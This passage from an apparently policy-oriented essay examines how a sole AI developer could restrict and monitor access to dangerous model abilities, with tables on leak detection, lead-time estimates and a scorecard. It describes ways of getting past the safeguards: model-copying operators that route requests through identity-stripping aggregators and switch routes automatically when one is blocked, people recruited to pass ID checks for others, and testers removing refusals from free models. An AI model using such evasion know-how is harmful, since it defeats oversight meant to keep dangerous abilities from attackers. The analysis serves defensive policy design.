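A legitimate customer can also pass access to people the developer never checked. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises a September 2026 document in which three American agencies accused the firms of copying US models since late 2024. Some of their requests went through cloud providers and aggregators, which remove data that identifies the customer. When a developer blocked one route, the operators automatically switched to another.

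Ownership creates a similar gap. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that were more than 50% owned by firms from countries it doesn't support. Qian explains that Chinese-backed firms could previously use Claude through foreign subsidiaries. A company with a 49% Chinese stake would still pass this ownership test, so a sole developer should check who controls a firm as well as who owns most of it.

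In the trusted tier, a firm with unvetted clients may use far more inference than its staff could need, or stray from its stated purpose. For example, a company given access for testing banks might start asking about power grids. The developer could require the firm to attach a fixed code to each client's requests, and let an independent auditor match a suspicious code to a name. Demanding a list of every client would expose confidential business relationships.

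### States that pool their quotas

Friendly governments could get around their inference quotas by splitting a large project among themselves, just as a ministry could split one among several accounts. Each government would appear to be within its limit. No state has an inference quota yet, so there are no cases of this.

Pooling might show up as idle quotas coming into use at the same time, or as the same code appearing in several countries' projects. High use per person is a weaker sign. Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that Chinese users may explain part of this, but a rich city with many technology firms could also rank first through legitimate use.

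Some pooling would be welcome, such as neighbouring states working together on an epidemic. The developer could let states register joint projects and apply one project limit to the whole group. Only secret pooling would then be a breach.

### What it costs to look

| Leak | Sign | What the developer has to examine | Less intrusive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or shared login | Sudden rise in use; logins from distant places | Users' locations, devices and working hours | Physical security keys; alerts to the organisation |
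| Resale | Accounts with the same payment method, timing or prompts | Payments and conversations of many honest users | Test purchases from resellers |
| Unvetted clients | Use that doesn't fit the firm's size or purpose | The firm's client list | Client codes that only an auditor can trace |
| Pooled quotas | Matching code or timing in several states | Confidential government work | Automated comparison inside a secure enclave |

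Identity checks can harm people who never use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for an official photo ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks for others. An earlier black market sold iris scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. Criminals can reuse a person's face to open fraudulent bank accounts, and that person may be blamed. Strict checks make sense for a trusted tier with thousands of users, but requiring them of everyone in the general tier would enlarge this market and probably wouldn't stop determined attackers.

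The American agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would unknowingly leave an ordinary customer with worse answers. Anthropic had tried something similar when it launched Fable 5, whose filter against copying passed some requests to a weaker model without notifying users. After complaints from AI researchers, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. A sole developer should never degrade answers in secret, because a hospital wrongly suspected of copying might act on bad advice and would have no comparable model to check it against.

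### The lead-time test

Even a tier without leaks protects people only while no comparable model is freely available. The developer therefore needs to know its lead time, the period between its model gaining a dangerous ability and a model without controls matching that ability.

Estimates of the current lead over models with published weights vary. Raschka's overall comparison put it at 93 days in early December. In June, the Stimson Center cited researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate of six to nine months. In September, *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) described the Chinese model Kimi K3 as within reach of the American frontier.

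Free models can lag further behind the most capable systems in a particular ability than they do overall. When the British and American government testing bodies had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step cyberattack in July, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. If free models still fell short on such an attack, their overall scores would be a poor reason to stop restricting cyber abilities.

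Rival companies can catch up faster than free models do. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5 Cyber to vetted security researchers*, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos did so in three. OpenAI had therefore come close to Anthropic within about a month of the Mythos announcement, though ten runs are too few to tell the models apart. But OpenAI restricted its model too, so attackers still couldn't use that ability freely.

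A sole developer could apply the lead-time test every three months. Testers would take the best free model, remove its refusals, give it good tools, and run the same test that led the developer to restrict its own model. If the scores were close, withholding the ability would no longer keep it from attackers, though it might still be just as dangerous. The developer would then have to lift the restriction or show what it still prevented.

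#### How a training ban would change the gap

On the first day of a ban, the developer's lead over outsiders would be about what it is now, because nobody can recall weights that are already public. It would grow as the developer trained stronger models and outsiders could not. Eventually, better algorithms would let outsiders match those models within the legal limit.

A rough formula gives the time this would take. Suppose the computing cost of a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, the rate that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cited, and better algorithms account for all of the fall. Then:

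Lead time in years = 2 × log₁₀(developer's training computation ÷ legal limit)

The logarithm is the number of tenfold improvements outsiders need. If cheaper chips account for half of the progress, each tenfold improvement in algorithms takes four years instead of two, so the lead doubles.

| Developer's training run (FLOP) | Legal limit (FLOP) | Lead if algorithms explain all the progress | Lead if they explain half |
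|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10^24 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 10^27 | 10^24 | 6 years | 12 years |
| 10^28 | 10^27 | 2 years | 4 years |

A ban could thus turn a lead of months into one of years, but several developments could shorten that lead. AI agents may speed up the search for better algorithms. If a tenfold improvement took six months, the six-year lead would shrink to 18 months. Outsiders could also improve existing free models with better tools, or train on answers collected from the developer's model. Theft of the model's weights would end the lead immediately.

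### Do restrictions do more harm than good?

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting advanced models does more harm than good in the long run. Other models will soon catch up, so restrictions give governments only a little time, which they waste if they concentrate on access instead of repairing vulnerable systems. While the US government was tightening control over models, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the main US civilian cybersecurity agency.

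Stimson also worries that restrictions let a few companies and officials decide who benefits from AI, and let a government punish a company it dislikes. Countries that fear losing access to American models may turn to Chinese ones. Stimson would rather governments support open models, which local developers can adapt and outsiders can inspect, and spend more on patching and stronger infrastructure.

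Its June forecast that a free model would have Mythos's risky abilities within a year was reasonable. By Raschka's measure, the best free model in December matched the best closed models of early September, although overall scores may overstate the free model's cyber skills.

The best reply is that restrictions give people time to make repairs. That was the reason for giving Mythos to the makers of major software first. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The case for restriction is stronger for biology, because vaccines and better ventilation take much longer than a software update.

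This reply works only if defenders use the time to repair flaws. Anthropic's scans found flaws in open-source code much faster than maintainers could repair them, which supports Stimson's view that finding flaws is not enough. A developer that restricts a cyber ability should also publish a repair plan that includes money for maintainers and a date for reviewing progress.

An enforced training ban would weaken Stimson's argument about time but strengthen its argument about power. Restrictions that last six years instead of three months give defenders far more time, but they also let whoever controls the developer decide for six years what everyone else may do, with no open model to fall back on. The benefits of the tiers would have to be large enough to justify that control, so the developer would need to measure them.

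### Access without benefit

Most figures on the spread of AI count users. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A developer could narrow that gap by giving everyone an account, but the accounts might not improve anyone's health or education.

Suppose the developer gives every pupil in a school an AI tutor, and the pupils who use it gain 0.25 standard deviations in mathematics, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. If only one pupil in ten uses the tutor, the average gain across the school is 0.025 standard deviations, but a count of accounts would still show that every pupil had access.

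A low average could mean that the tutor teaches badly or that few pupils opened it. A better model would help if the teaching is bad, but if pupils aren't using the tutor, the school may need to train its teachers and set aside lesson time for it.

More use of an AI tutor isn't always better, because a pupil who lets it do the homework may learn less than one who never uses the tutor. A higher class average can also hide a widening gap between pupils if the strongest gain most.

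Randomised trials would measure these effects. A sole developer couldn't serve every school at once, so it could choose the first ones by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. By the usual statistical standards, a trial that assigns pupils individually needs about 250 in each group to detect a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, and more than 6,000 to detect a gain of 0.05. Trials that assign whole schools need more pupils. The developer should therefore run a few large trials with teachers, clinics or farmers instead of hundreds of small pilots, and record both how much people used the model and what changed for them.

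### A scorecard for the first year

Counting known leaks can be misleading, since a developer that looks harder will find more. An outside board could hire testers to leak access on purpose, for example by sharing a trusted login with someone who has not been vetted. If the developer catches six of ten planted leaks and finds 12 real ones, the total number of real leaks is probably around 20.

The same board should fill in the scorecard and publish it. The thresholds below are starting points, and the board should set its own before the year begins.

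| Tier | Safety measure | Benefit measure | Result that should prompt a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tier | Time that outside testers need to obtain a withheld ability | Gains in randomised trials, including for the poorest users | Testers succeed within a week: tighten that filter. No gain in two large trials: pay for training and local support before adding capacity |
| Trusted tier | Estimated unauthorised users per 10,000 logins, including contractors | Share of serious flaws repaired within 90 days | More than one unauthorised user: pause admissions. Under half repaired: give priority to organisations that can change the code |
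| Researchers and testers | Logins and altered models still active after their end date | Serious problems found that the developer had missed | Any still active: pause new grants until staff find the cause. No problems found: check whether access is too shallow or the testers too friendly |
| State quotas | Secret joint projects above the project limit | Share of the quota that reaches hospitals, schools and the public | One confirmed case: apply a single project limit to those states. Under a fifth: send more of the quota directly to the general tier |
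| Licensed operators | Unexplained transfers of data out of the building | Important services that the hosted model could not provide | One unexplained transfer: disable the copy while inspectors investigate. No such services: replace the copy with hosted access |
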